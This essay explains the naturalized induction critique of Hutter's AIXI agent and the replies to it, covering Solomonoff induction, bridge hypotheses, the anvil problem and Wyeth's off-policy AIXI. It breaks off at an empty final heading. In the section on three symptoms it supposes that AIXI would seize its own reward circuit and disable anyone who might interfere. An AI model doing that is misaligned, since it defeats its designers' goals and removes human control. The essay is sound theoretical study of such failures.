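# The naturalized induction critique of AIXI

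## AIXI, Solomonoff induction and the LessWrong posts

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who published a book on it in 2005, combined Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction, with the rule that an agent should take the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but it serves as a standard for judging agents that people can build.

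The naturalized induction critique holds that AIXI is a poor standard. Rob Bensinger made the case in a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, and drew much of it from the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that AIXI cannot represent itself as a physical part of the world that other physical things can damage, improve or destroy, and that no amount of computing power would change that. Because the alleged fault is in AIXI's definition, the definition needs to be explained first.

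### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence of 0s and 1s will continue, given its start. Such a sequence can encode anything from a film to a newspaper, so the method applies broadly. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints 0s and 1s.

Solomonoff induction starts with a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. This choice determines each program's length in bits. A program of length ℓ gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. (No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights would add up to infinity.) As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output contradicts the data and rescales the remaining weights. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print 1 next.

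Suppose the data so far are 010101. The second digit rules out an 8-bit program that prints 0 forever. A 10-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever fits the data, and so does a 13-bit program that alternates for six digits and then prints only 1s. The 13-bit program is three bits longer, so it gets one eighth of the weight, 1/8192 against 1/1024. If these were the only two programs left, the method would give the 10-bit program a probability of 8/9, and would therefore predict that the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next digit were 1 instead, the 10-bit program would be ruled out and the 13-bit program would have all the weight. In the real method, infinitely many programs fit the data at every stage, and many of them do something strange afterward.

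For any given computable predictor, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a fixed amount. If the best rule for the data takes 1000 bits to write down, it will outweigh the other rules once its predictions have been better by 1000 bits. Only an uncomputable method can offer this guarantee, because every computable predictor does infinitely worse than some other one on some sequence. A second program can simulate the predictor and always print the digit to which it gives the lowest probability, and a third can simulate the second and predict every digit correctly.

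Some programs print a few digits and then compute forever without printing another. Their weight counts toward neither possible next digit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Hutter calls this kind of probability assignment a semimeasure, and some later authors interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death.

### AIXI and AIXItl

A Solomonoff inductor only watches. AIXI also acts. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output. In cycle k, AIXI picks its action by this formula:

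```
aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q runs over all programs with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ
```

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts number the cycles. The present cycle is k, and m is the last one the agent plans for. U is the universal Turing machine, q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Σ adds up over all the possibilities, max takes the best value, and argmax gives the action with the best value.

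The formula is easiest to read from the right. For a given run of actions and percepts, it adds up the weights of all programs that would output those percepts in response to those actions. This sum excludes programs that got the past wrong, which is Solomonoff's discarding step. The formula then multiplies the sum by the reward still to come in that run. Finally, it works backward from cycle m to cycle k, averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action at each cycle. The averaging and choosing alternate because the agent sees each percept before it picks its next action.

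The sum over all programs makes AIXI uncomputable. Hutter's AIXItl is a computable variant that considers only decision programs at most l bits long that run for at most t steps per cycle. It searches for proofs that a program does not overestimate its future reward, then follows the program with the highest proven estimate. The time per cycle is on the order of t · 2^l, which exceeds 10^300 steps when l is 1000 bits.

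AIXItl, like AIXI, was not a blueprint. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. He and several colleagues, who had built a small working approximation the year before, compared its role to that of the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines optimal behavior when computation is unlimited and so guides the design of practical methods. But Hutter made a strong claim for AIXI as an ideal. In a passage that Bensinger (2014) quotes in *The Problem with AIXI*, he calls it "the most intelligent environment-independent system possible", in a sense he goes on to define. The naturalized induction critique disputes this claim, so pointing out that nobody can run AIXI does not answer the critique.

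### The boundary in the formula

The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ specifies AIXI's entire relation to the world. The program q represents everything outside the agent, and the two interact only through the actions q receives and the percepts it returns. The summing and maximizing happen outside q. A program q may describe a laboratory containing a computer with a camera attached, but nothing in the formula identifies that computer with the calculation now producing aₖ. The formula also maximizes over actions in every cycle through m, as if the agent were certain to exist in each one and still choose by the same rule.

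In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) pictures the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, Alice and Everett. Whatever Alice writes on her output tape appears on Everett's input tape, and vice versa. Hutter calls this setup the cybernetic agent model. In a toy version, Alice considers four hypotheses, each with a probability of 25%: Everett always answers 0, always answers 1, copies her last digit, or reverses it. She writes a 1 and gets a 1 back, which leaves "always 1" and "copies" at 50% each. If Alice wants to receive 1s, she will now write 1 forever.

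She will also never find out which of the two is true. That does her no harm here, but a similar failure to explore can harm AIXI. In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal machine matters little in the long run because changing it alters the weights by a bounded factor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the choice can matter much more for AIXI. AIXI explores too little, so it can keep the bias of an unlucky prior indefinitely, and some priors make it malfunction badly. This seriously limits AIXI's claim to be optimal, but it is unrelated to the boundary between Alice and Everett.

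Bensinger objects to that boundary. René Descartes held that mind and body act on each other but that each could exist without the other. Bensinger calls a model Cartesian if it treats the reasoner as able to affect the physical universe and learn from it, but not as identical with any process in it. Alice fits this description because she has hypotheses about which digits Everett will send, but none in which Everett scribbles over her work tape or switches her off. A real volcano damages a robot by melting it, whatever the robot's sensors report. Bensinger distinguishes this fault from the "anvil problem", Yudkowsky's name for the worry that AIXI would wreck its own hardware because it cannot expect its experience to end. A Cartesian reasoner need not think itself immortal, but in his view AIXI has both problems.

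AIXI's notation clearly separates the agent from its environment. It is less clear whether this separation does any harm, and Hutter reportedly thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice.

### The posts and their authorship

The series has five parts. "Building Phenomenological Bridges" came out on December 23, 2013, although the critique is usually dated to 2014. "Bridge Collapse" followed on February 18, 2014, with a short companion piece, "Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?". "Solomonoff Cartesianism", which turns from toy models to AIXI, had reader comments by March 2. "The Problem with AIXI" appeared on March 18. It is a mock dialogue between "Rob B" and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Bensinger warns that Xia's opinions need not match those of Hutter or any other real theorist.

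Bensinger planned the series and wrote the drafts after Yudkowsky set down his thoughts on the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Yudkowsky and others then commented heavily on the drafts. This process was meant to get the problem written up while using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible. In the dialogue, Bensinger describes himself as "channeling Yudkowsky's arguments, and supplying some of my own", without marking which are which. In the shorter wiki version of *The Problem with AIXI*, "Rob" speaks for both men. But in a comment under the full version, Bensinger thanks Yudkowsky, Alex Mennen, Nisan Stiennon and other reviewers, and adds that they do not necessarily endorse everything in the posts with confidence. Three AIXI researchers also read a draft, and Bensinger posted their replies without names.

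So an argument's appearance in the series is not enough to attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he stated the main conclusion himself. In the comments under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse*, he wrote that AIXI will not work as a conceptual foundation and that the problem lies in Solomonoff induction itself. He still thought that Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another theorist of universal AI, had come fairly close to describing a sound agent with unlimited computing power.

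### Cai and the bridge

The first post uses a toy reasoner named Cai to explain what AIXI is supposed to lack. Cai sees a sequence of colors (cyan, magenta and yellow) and has to predict the next ones. It supposes that it is the black middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that the tiles around it change color by fixed laws, and that it sees the colors in groups of four, one each from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY.

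Two hypotheses fit what Cai saw. On the first, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta. The cyan that Cai saw to the north in the third group must then have been a tile that turned from white to black, and the laws of the grid need special clauses about when tiles do that. On the second hypothesis, the grid's only law is that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. The northern tile had turned gray, but it looked cyan because Cai perceives gray tiles to the north as if they were black. The second hypothesis has simpler physics than the first but a more complicated link between physics and experience, and the two predict different things about what Cai will see later.

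Bensinger calls that link a bridge hypothesis, a revisable belief about which physical states correspond to the reasoner's own experiences or computations. A reasoner has to evaluate its bridge hypotheses together with its physical hypotheses, because complexity can be moved from one to the other. If bridge hypotheses could be arbitrarily complex, Cai could decide that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each correspond to some elaborate experience. If they had to be as simple as possible, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

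AIXI also has a bridge, but it is fixed. If the environment program prints a 3, AIXI perceives a 3. AIXI can be uncertain about which program is running, but, as Bensinger puts it, it cannot wonder whether its sensation of "3" is the same thing as some pattern of bits inside that program.

Cai's own bridge also has to cover more than the surrounding tiles. A single black tile could not do Cai's thinking, so if Cai is in the grid at all, it must be a large pattern of smaller tiles. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger gives it a sensor on its left side, a motor on its right, and the goal of turning as many tiles gray as possible. If Cai comes to believe that its color experiences depend on the left-hand tiles, it can work out that a blow to those tiles would end the experiences, leave its later actions badly informed, and result in fewer gray tiles. It then protects the sensor without anyone having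 listed "blow to the sensor" as a danger.

The missing theory behind this behavior is called naturalized induction. Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, describes the task as building a prediction method that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. The method would need a prior over simple physical worlds and another over simple bridges, and it would have to locate itself in those worlds as one process among others.

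Bensinger concedes in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that a permanent line between bridge beliefs and physical ones is risky, and that designers might penalize complexity too heavily or too lightly in one kind relative to the other. He keeps the bridge because a reasoner needs beliefs, something that changes them, and a connection between the two. Without the bridge, Cai would collect color data and then discard it. The only possible alternative he mentions is updateless decision theory, in which an agent settles on a whole policy in advance instead of revising its beliefs as it goes, but he says he does not understand it well enough to judge.

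Bensinger had no algorithm to replace AIXI. Xia complains in the dialogue that "Let's be more naturalistic" is a bumper sticker, and Bensinger grants that his alternative might have worse flaws, hidden for now by its vagueness. That is a weakness when criticizing a theory with an exact definition and theorems, but AIXI could still have a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. Formal proposals came later. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published one, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021, and in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) Kosoy explained how it was meant to help with naturalized induction.

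## The critics' case: AIXI cannot place itself in the world

A boundary in a formula is harmless if the agent still behaves well, so Bensinger starts with three ways he expects AIXI to behave badly: it would not avoid its own destruction, it would seize control of its own rewards, and it would not improve itself. An agent could show any of these symptoms, as he calls them, for other reasons, but in AIXI's case he takes them as signs that it cannot describe its own reasoning as something that happens in the world.

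### Three symptoms

Bensinger calls the failure to avoid destruction immortalism. In one thought experiment, someone finds a way to run AIXI, puts it in charge of a robot, and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own head. Yudkowsky predicted this in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed. The wiki entry *anvil problem* quotes him as saying that AIXI and AIXItl will do it "just to see what happens", because they cannot conceive that an outside event could change the structure of their own computations.

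AIXI could predict the fall of the anvil as well as any physicist. But it would then compare the percepts that might follow the impact, although none will. Bensinger says it is hard to know what AIXI would expect to perceive. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had learned that grit on the camera lens blurs its view, it might expect to see better once the camera is gone.

Yudkowsky's prediction is stronger than this argument supports. An agent that cannot foresee its death lacks one reason to avoid dropping the anvil on itself, but it still needs a reason to do it. AIXI tends to explore too little, so it might never try this out of curiosity alone.

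AIXI would seize control of its rewards, a problem Bensinger calls preference solipsism, because it values nothing else. An AIXItl with only an outward-facing camera could still learn about the computer behind the camera from its shadow, a mirror, or a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. In time it could locate the circuit that registers its rewards. Tampering with that circuit would produce reward more reliably than making discoveries, so AIXItl would do it and would have a motive to disable anyone who might interfere.

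The third symptom is that AIXI fails to improve itself. It may recognize that a camera and a computer carry signals between it and the rest of the world, but it will not regard the computer as itself. So it cannot work out that certain changes to the hardware would make it reason better, or that it will stop thinking when the battery runs out.

Two of these are mistakes by AIXI's own standard, which is to maximize expected total reward. If it drops the anvil, it loses the later rewards it expected. If it passes up a useful upgrade, it also loses reward, although this applies more to limited agents such as AIXItl than to AIXI, which already has all the computing power it could use. Seizing the reward channel is not a mistake by that standard, because it increases the agent's reward. It is a problem for the designers, who wanted scientific discoveries.

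Preference solipsism is also poor evidence against AIXI's method of prediction. Alex Mennen, who reviewed the posts, had proposed a variant of AIXI whose preferences are about what happens inside the environment program instead of its own input. Bensinger expected this change to make the reward problem easier to solve, but the variant keeps Solomonoff induction and the boundary that comes with it. The case against the boundary therefore depends mainly on the other two symptoms.

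A reader commented under the dialogue that children also do things that would kill them if nobody stepped in. Bensinger answers by distinguishing errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a bad prior. A newborn drops things on itself because it has never seen anyone get hurt. AIXI is supposed to make only this first kind of error, for which it can't be blamed. But he argues that AIXI's prior would make it misjudge its own death even with more data, which, if he is right, is a flaw in the ideal itself.

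### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about itself

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, and no computer program can do what AIXI does, so AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis space. No evidence could convince it that a machine running AIXI exists, let alone that it is that machine.

AIXItl is computable, but its search of about t · 2^l steps per cycle far exceeds the t steps that it allows any program it considers. Even if l were only 10 bits, AIXItl would run about a thousand times longer than any of them. (Bensinger adds that AIXItl is itself longer than l bits, but a short program can carry out a very long search, so the running time is the better reason.)

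AIXI's inability to simulate itself is not obviously a serious defect. Xia, who defends AIXI in the dialogue, points out that human mathematicians reason about uncomputable things all the time, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. Bensinger is more concerned that AIXI cannot apply what it learns about others to itself. A person who has never taken a hallucinogen can learn how it affects other people and conclude that it would probably affect her the same way, because she counts herself as one of them. AIXI can study human brains too, and may predict them better than she can, but it has no reason to think that what is true of them is true of itself. If two identical AIXItl agents met, neither could fully model the other. If one then watched an anvil crush the other, it would just receive another percept, and its own percepts would continue as before.

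Another cause is the formula's assumption that AIXI will go on choosing by the same rule. Suppose a robot running AIXI can hold a strong magnet against its own casing for an immediate reward of 1, but the magnet will scramble its computer, which will act at random from then on. In each of the next ten cycles, one of ten possible actions earns a reward of 1, and AIXI knows which one. If it leaves the magnet alone, it will collect 10. The formula values using the magnet at 1 + 10 = 11, because it fills in the best action at every later cycle. A scrambled computer would find the right action only a tenth of the time, so the true expected total is 1 + 1 = 2. AIXI therefore uses the magnet, for an expected loss of 8. It would avoid this error if it gave enough weight to programs in which the magnet changes what its actions do, and its defenders rely on that possibility.

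Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a related argument with a game whose outcome depends on an agent's code as well as its actions. AIXItl runs on the computer of a robot that carries cargo worth $1. A second robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100 and will swap only if the first eight registers of the other robot's computer plainly commit it to dropping its own cargo. A short program written for the purpose wins easily. AIXItl never wins, however large it is and however often it plays, because it controls only its output register and must keep running the same program. Even an AIXItl that understood Omega perfectly would lack the action it needs. In a less contrived version, the other player cannot read code but can detect heat. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if the other player defects, which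 it does whenever AIXItl's hardware warms up. AIXItl cannot suspend its enormous search, so it gets 1. Soares grants that an AIXItl outside the game could write the winning program, and he calls AIXI a powerful model. He concludes only that a physical AIXItl is not superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and program length.

The last cause is AIXI's fixed bridge between experience and the world. Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reports the state of each transistor in its computer. AIXI would soon learn how its hardware behaves and how the hardware's states correlate with everything else it observes. Bensinger replies that AIXI would get very good at predicting the scanner but would still be sure that its next action will follow from its present memories, even if the scanner is pointing at the cells that hold those memories and something is about to erase them. In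 his view, AIXI has no hypothesis that those cells are its memory, and extra data cannot supply one.

### The argument about halting programs

An obvious repair is to give AIXI's programs an instruction to halt, so that some hypotheses predict an end to experience. Alternatively, the programs could print a third symbol, 2, to stand for death, and the designers could delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. (The hypothesis space already includes programs that compute forever without printing again, which later work on death uses.) Bensinger accepts that AIXI could then represent something like death, but he argues that it would never assign death a high probability.

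Suppose a 1000-bit program has correctly predicted every percept so far and keeps printing percepts after the anvil lands. A second program is the same except for ten more bits, which make it halt when the anvil lands. Those ten bits divide its prior weight by 2^10, or 1024. Both programs fit every percept so far, so AIXI cannot discard either, and the ratio of their weights stays at 1024 to 1 however long AIXI has been running. If these were the only programs left, AIXI would put the probability of halting at 1/1025, or about 0.1%.

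Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 100 if it leaves the anvil alone. The shorter program predicts a reward of 101 if AIXI drops the anvil, and the longer one predicts nothing. The expected reward from dropping it is 101 × 1024/1025, or about 100.9, so AIXI drops it. Only the halt itself could favor the longer program over the shorter one, and by then AIXI no longer exists to learn from it.

Xia's counterexample is the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, after which a Solomonoff inductor should give a high probability to 2 and then an endless run of zeros. It can therefore predict that a signal will fade out for good, even if it has never seen one do so. Bensinger answers that an agent's life looks nothing like a countdown. By the time AIXI reaches the edge of a cliff, it has a long, complicated history in which every run of zeros has been followed by a 1 and every punishment has stopped. He compares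 AIXI to someone whose toaster keeps burning and cutting them in ways they had not thought possible. That person would hardly conclude that one more attempt at toast will end the universe, and AIXI would consider its own death about as implausible.

In the comments he adds that halting is the wrong idea of death. A program that halts describes everything ending, but a person who fears death or writes a will is thinking of a world that continues without her.

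The calculation is sound, but it depends on the assumption that the program predicting death is the longer one. I chose the ten-bit difference above for illustration.

 

### Naturalistic programs inside AIXI

AIXI's hypothesis space contains every computable way of predicting, including programs that reason as the critics would like. Xia argues that this answers the critique, because if a naturalistic reasoner predicts better, AIXI will give it more and more weight and end up predicting as it does. A large enough AIXItl would contain a simulation of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl.

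Bensinger replies that containing a good reasoner does not help an agent that has no reason to trust it. Someone who ran every possible program without checking any of them against the data would also be running a copy of Bensinger. AIXI does check programs against the data, but it weighs them only by their length and by how well they have predicted its past percepts. He claims that for every program that correctly predicts what an anvil would do to AIXI, a simpler one fits AIXI's past percepts and predicts that its experience will continue. The naturalistic program's predictions would prove better only when AIXI was destroyed.

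He put the point another way to a reader called Cyan, who had raised the same objection. AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical one, meaning a hypothesis about which part of the world one is. Similarly, a complete map of a city does not show where you are standing. AIXI might have a program that describes every atom in a laboratory, including those of the computer on the bench, but no hypothesis of the form "that computer is me".

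Cyan, a practicing statistician, doubted that the programs predicting continued percepts after AIXI's destruction are shorter. A program might simulate the laboratory and read AIXI's percepts off the simulated camera. When the simulated anvil crushes that camera, the program's ordinary laws already determine what happens to the signal. To keep the pictures coming, the program would need an extra clause exempting the camera from physics, which would make it longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, pointed out that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must single out the camera anyway, to specify where the percepts come from. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn where its percepts come from, whereas the exemption from physics is false.

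Nobody in the exchange worked out the length of an actual program, and which program is longer may well depend on the universal machine chosen and on what the agent has seen. The disagreement matters because the ten-bit calculation gives the opposite result if the program that denies death is the longer one. Bensinger wrote that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, then "the criticism of AIXI ...".

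The indexical point does not depend on program lengths, but it is harder to turn into a prediction about behavior. An agent that never thinks "that computer is me" might still protect the computer if it expects its rewards to stop when the computer breaks.

### What the critics want instead

AIXI looks for the simplest program that would send it the percepts it has received. The critics want a reasoner that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which something like itself would come to have those percepts.

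Several readers thought that updateless decision theory already did this. One described a version in which the agent has a prior over programs for the whole world and a complete copy of its own source code. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world will turn out like that". To prove one, it has to find the places in the world where something behaves as its own program does, so it would discover its hardware without being told what a transistor is.

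Yudkowsky found this exciting and thought that it might answer part of the question of how to write bridge hypotheses. But the equation he knew for the theory still chose among maps from sensory sequences to actions, which takes for granted what the agent's senses are. He listed several problems that it left open:

- which universes the reasoner should consider, and with what prior probabilities
- how exactly it should identify the processes in a universe that carry out the same computation as itself
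- how it can reason with a model smaller than the world, moving between physical laws and large objects without simulating every atom
- how it should modify itself, given that it consists of parts
- how it should update its beliefs when nothing settles in advance where its senses begin

Bensinger's list of subproblems overlaps with this one and adds two. One is how far the hypothesis space should extend, for example whether it should include worlds with time travel or with machines that compute uncomputable things. The other is how a reasoner should take its own existence into account, especially if there may be several copies of it.

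The critics did not claim to have solved any of these problems. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses, the critics' central idea, "extremely awkward" and worries that a framework that works for one kind of brain might fail once that brain expands its visual cortex onto new hardware.

The follow-up work began with an attempt to state the problem exactly. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper in which Soares divides the problem in two. In the induction problem, an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. In the interaction problem, it must learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. Soares discusses attempts to formalize both and the difficulties they run into. *Embedded Agency* (2019) was still an informal survey of obstacles. For example, an agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe,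 and the agent's own parts can change or work against one another.

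## The defenders' case: AIXI can learn what it needs

AIXI's defenders mostly accept that it has no hypothesis about which part of the world it is, but they argue that it doesn't need one to protect its hardware.

Bensinger invented Xia, the defender in the dialogue. The real defenders include the anonymous AIXI specialists who read his drafts in 2014, several LessWrong commenters, and Hutter, whose opinion comes secondhand from Cole Wyeth. Wyeth, a PhD student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, has done the most to put the defense into mathematical form. Most of his case for AIXI is in forum posts, which often change his own mind, rather than in his papers, which he hopes to stand by in ten years.

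### The specialists' replies

One specialist imagines AIXI running on a fantastic chip in a robot that gets its rewards by radio. The specialist sees no real difference, for this agent, between receiving no more percepts and receiving the same percept forever, such as a black image with the lowest possible reward. AIXI can represent a screen that goes black forever, but whether it would expect this depends, again, on the lengths of the programs.

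Another specialist estimated that, before AIXI has any experience, it assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(t)) to dying at time t, where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints t. For a patternless number near a million, that is roughly one in a million. The specialist thought that suitable experience could push the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and said this claim deserved a formal proof or disproof.

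The specialists were less worried about AIXI's inability to model itself completely. Humans can't model themselves completely either, and the first specialist suspected that no agent can, but had no formal version of the claim. People can, however, learn how their observations depend on their earlier actions and observations, and AIXI learns exactly this.

The same specialist answered the charge that AIXI cannot reason about tampering with its chip. Suppose that after cycle 718, action a₁ has the effect that a₂ used to have. AIXI will believe that it took a₁ and will see its right arm stretch out instead of its left. AIXI's hypothesis space includes a program for an environment with that switch, as it does for any other computable change to AIXI's actions or sensors. If the change is uncomputable, no computable agent could learn it either. The same argument covers the magnet that scrambles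 AIXI's computer. Under a program that randomizes AIXI's actions after the magnet touches the casing, AIXI correctly values the magnet at 2 instead of 11.

AIXI still has to give that program enough weight before it picks up the magnet. A commenter called V_V also thought such programs resolved Bensinger's objection, but asked how AIXI would come to favor them in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Humans seem to manage through innate expectations and tutoring, and V_V supposed that AIXI could do something similar.

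Other commenters described experiences that might teach AIXI what it needs to know. In itaibn0's example, a single AIXI runs on machines in several cities, and the machines share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, AIXI loses its view of that city and its power to act there, so it could work out what losing the last machine would mean. Itaibn0 admitted that cutting the cables between machines would be harder to analyze, because it would split the agent. In dankane's example, AIXI notices a large computer whose outputs always match its own. It makes a harmless change to the computer, sees that its actions now have different effects, and concludes that it acts on the world through this machine.

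Bensinger called dankane's scenario reasonable but replied that AIXI would regard the computer as a tool. People experiment more cautiously on what they take to be themselves than on a useful toy. Dankane answered that AIXI would still expect to lose all influence over its percepts if the computer broke, which seems reason enough to be careful. I think dankane has the stronger argument about the anvil, although an agent that protects its computer as a tool may still fail to see how an upgrade would improve its thinking.

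### Training AIXI to be careful

Children survive their early mistakes because adults watch over them, and AIXI could have supervisors too. In Xia's simplest proposal, a human with a reward button and a punishment button lowers AIXI's reward a little as it lifts the anvil or nears a volcano. AIXI generalizes extremely well, so after learning to avoid eight deadly things, it should recognize a ninth.

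Bensinger has several answers. Punishing AIXI for going near cliffs works if its job is curing cancer, but not if its job is rescuing climbers. AIXI would also learn what its programmers consider deadly, so it would ignore a danger it expected them to miss. It might notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and try the cliff once nobody is there. Small punishments would not stop it from jumping if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. To prevent that, the punishment it expects must be about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and then fear of the punishment might dominate everything it does.

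Xia next suggests letting AIXI practice with mild damage, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse so that it sees its right arm slow down. Bensinger objects that AIXI can't learn from some kinds of damage. If it tampers with its memory, for example, it may forget having done so. Xia would punish AIXI for getting close to such tampering, but this again makes AIXI depend on what the programmers foresee. Rewarding AIXI for upgrades has a similar drawback, since it would learn which changes please people instead of which ones improve its thinking.

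One odd proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger doubts that this false belief would affect only how AIXI treats its body. If AIXI fears hell too much to test the belief, it may also avoid harmless actions. If it does test the belief, it may work out that its programmers put it in hell temporarily and that destroying its body with an anvil would not send it back.

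A less exotic remedy is pain, which the commenter Peterdjones argued keeps most people from suicidal stupidity. He added that an AIXI that occasionally destroys itself wastes only money. Bensinger replied that pain does not stop people from texting while driving, and that an agent that needs constant ad hoc supervision would struggle to outperform humans. But he also took the fact that humans do not drop anvils on their heads as a sign that better reasoning than AIXI's is possible. A commenter on Wyeth's later work pointed out that people who cannot feel pain do comparable things, such as jumping off roofs to impress friends or walking on injured feet until they need an amputation. Human caution may therefore depend less on naturalistic reasoning than Bensinger assumed.

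Wyeth agrees that giving AIXI something like pain would be wise. The designers could do this without explaining to AIXI what its body is, because anyone who builds a robot has to choose its reward signals anyway. AIXI could receive pain signals long before it understood what they meant, and learn to avoid whatever causes them.

All of these remedies supply data, but Bensinger mainly objects to AIXI's prior. If he is right, training might hide the fault in familiar situations without removing it. The defenders therefore need to show that ordinary experience can correct AIXI's beliefs about tampering, which Wyeth has tried to do.

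### Hutter's view and off-policy AIXI

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He argues that AIXI would watch its own actions through its camera, as a person writing on paper sees both the words and the hand holding the pen. It would then form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions. Hutter adds that people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. He does not dispute the critics' description of AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Wyeth call the original agent a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game.

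Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil problem for some time before they noticed that they had slightly different agents in mind. Maximizing expected reward from the start determines what AIXI does only after histories that it could have produced itself. This leaves open what AIXI does "off-policy", when something such as tampering has put actions in its history that it would not have chosen.

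The obvious extension takes the recorded actions at face value. AIXI then behaves as if a clumsy friend had been playing a game and then handed it the controller. It can learn about the game from the friend's mistakes, but not that anyone has interfered with the controller. Wyeth calls such interference action corruption, and he thinks this version of AIXI might well have the anvil problem.

His alternative ignores the record of actions and recomputes what AIXI would have chosen, given the percepts it received:

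```
a*(e)ₜ = π(a*(e)₁ e₁ … a*(e)ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁)
```

Here e is the sequence of percepts, π is AIXI's ordinary policy (its rule for turning histories into actions), and a*(e)ₜ is the recomputed action in cycle t. Off-policy AIXI, written π_off, always takes this action. If its camera shows the robot doing something else, that is evidence of corruption.

Suppose a robot has learned that it earns 1 whenever it moves left and 0 whenever it moves right. Engineers then switch on a coil beside its computer, and for ten cycles the coil swaps left and right. The obvious extension of AIXI chooses left, moves right and finds "right" in its record. Since right has always earned 0, the record fits what it has learned. It keeps choosing left and earns nothing in all ten cycles. Off-policy AIXI also moves right at first, but it works out that it had chosen left. If it needs two cycles to conclude that the coil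 reverses its controls, it can choose right in the other eight, move left each time, and earn 8.

Wyeth's theorem makes this precise. Let μ be the environment and f the corruption, meaning the probability of each action being carried out, given the one chosen and the history so far. Let μ_f be an environment with the corruption built in, which receives the chosen action, alters it according to f, and then responds as μ would. For every sequence of percepts e,

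```
Σ_{a′} P(a′, e | μ, f∘π_off) = P(a*(e), e | μ_f, π)
```

where a′ is the sequence of actions carried out and f∘π_off is off-policy AIXI with its actions corrupted. In words, corrupted off-policy AIXI in the original environment receives any given percepts with the same probability as uncorrupted AIXI in the altered environment. Its expected reward is therefore the same too. The proof is short: π_off ignores the actions carried out, so the percepts alone determine what it chooses, and adding up over everything f might do to those choices gives the definition of μ_f.

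If f is computable, AIXI can learn μ_f like any other environment. Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. "Optimally" here means by AIXI's own standard, so the agent still has any faults caused by an unlucky prior or too little exploration.

Although the robot has still not encountered an anvil, Wyeth expects that after enough harmless tampering, the simplest programs that predict the tampering will describe the physics of the robot's computer. The same physics implies that crushing the computer would permanently corrupt the robot's actions, possibly ending all reward. In the earlier example, where AIXI expected a reward of 101 for dropping the anvil and 100 otherwise, a 2% chance of losing all reward would have stopped it, since 0.98 × 101 is about 99. The engineers' lessons would only have to raise AIXI's estimate of that chance above about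 1%.

This last step is an informal argument, not part of the theorem. Every swap the robot has seen ended when the engineers switched off the coil, and Bensinger could say that AIXI will expect the next corruption to end as well. Wyeth relies on a single account of the circuits being simpler than separate rules for coils and anvils. That is plausible, but again nobody has worked out how long the programs are.

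Wyeth concedes other limits. The argument assumes a very good approximation to AIXI, but real approximations would often miss the best action. With more computing power, such an agent might see its earlier mistakes as corrupted actions and learn that more computing power reduces corruption. That would give it a reason to upgrade, but Wyeth could not prove that this happens. He also agreed with a commenter that the agent may find increases in intelligence harder to understand than decreases. Off-policy AIXI also learns about its place in the world only through interference. Seeing that computers exist might not be enough for it to consider that it is part of the universe, although Wyeth is unsure whether this would cause trouble in practice.

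### The opposite worry

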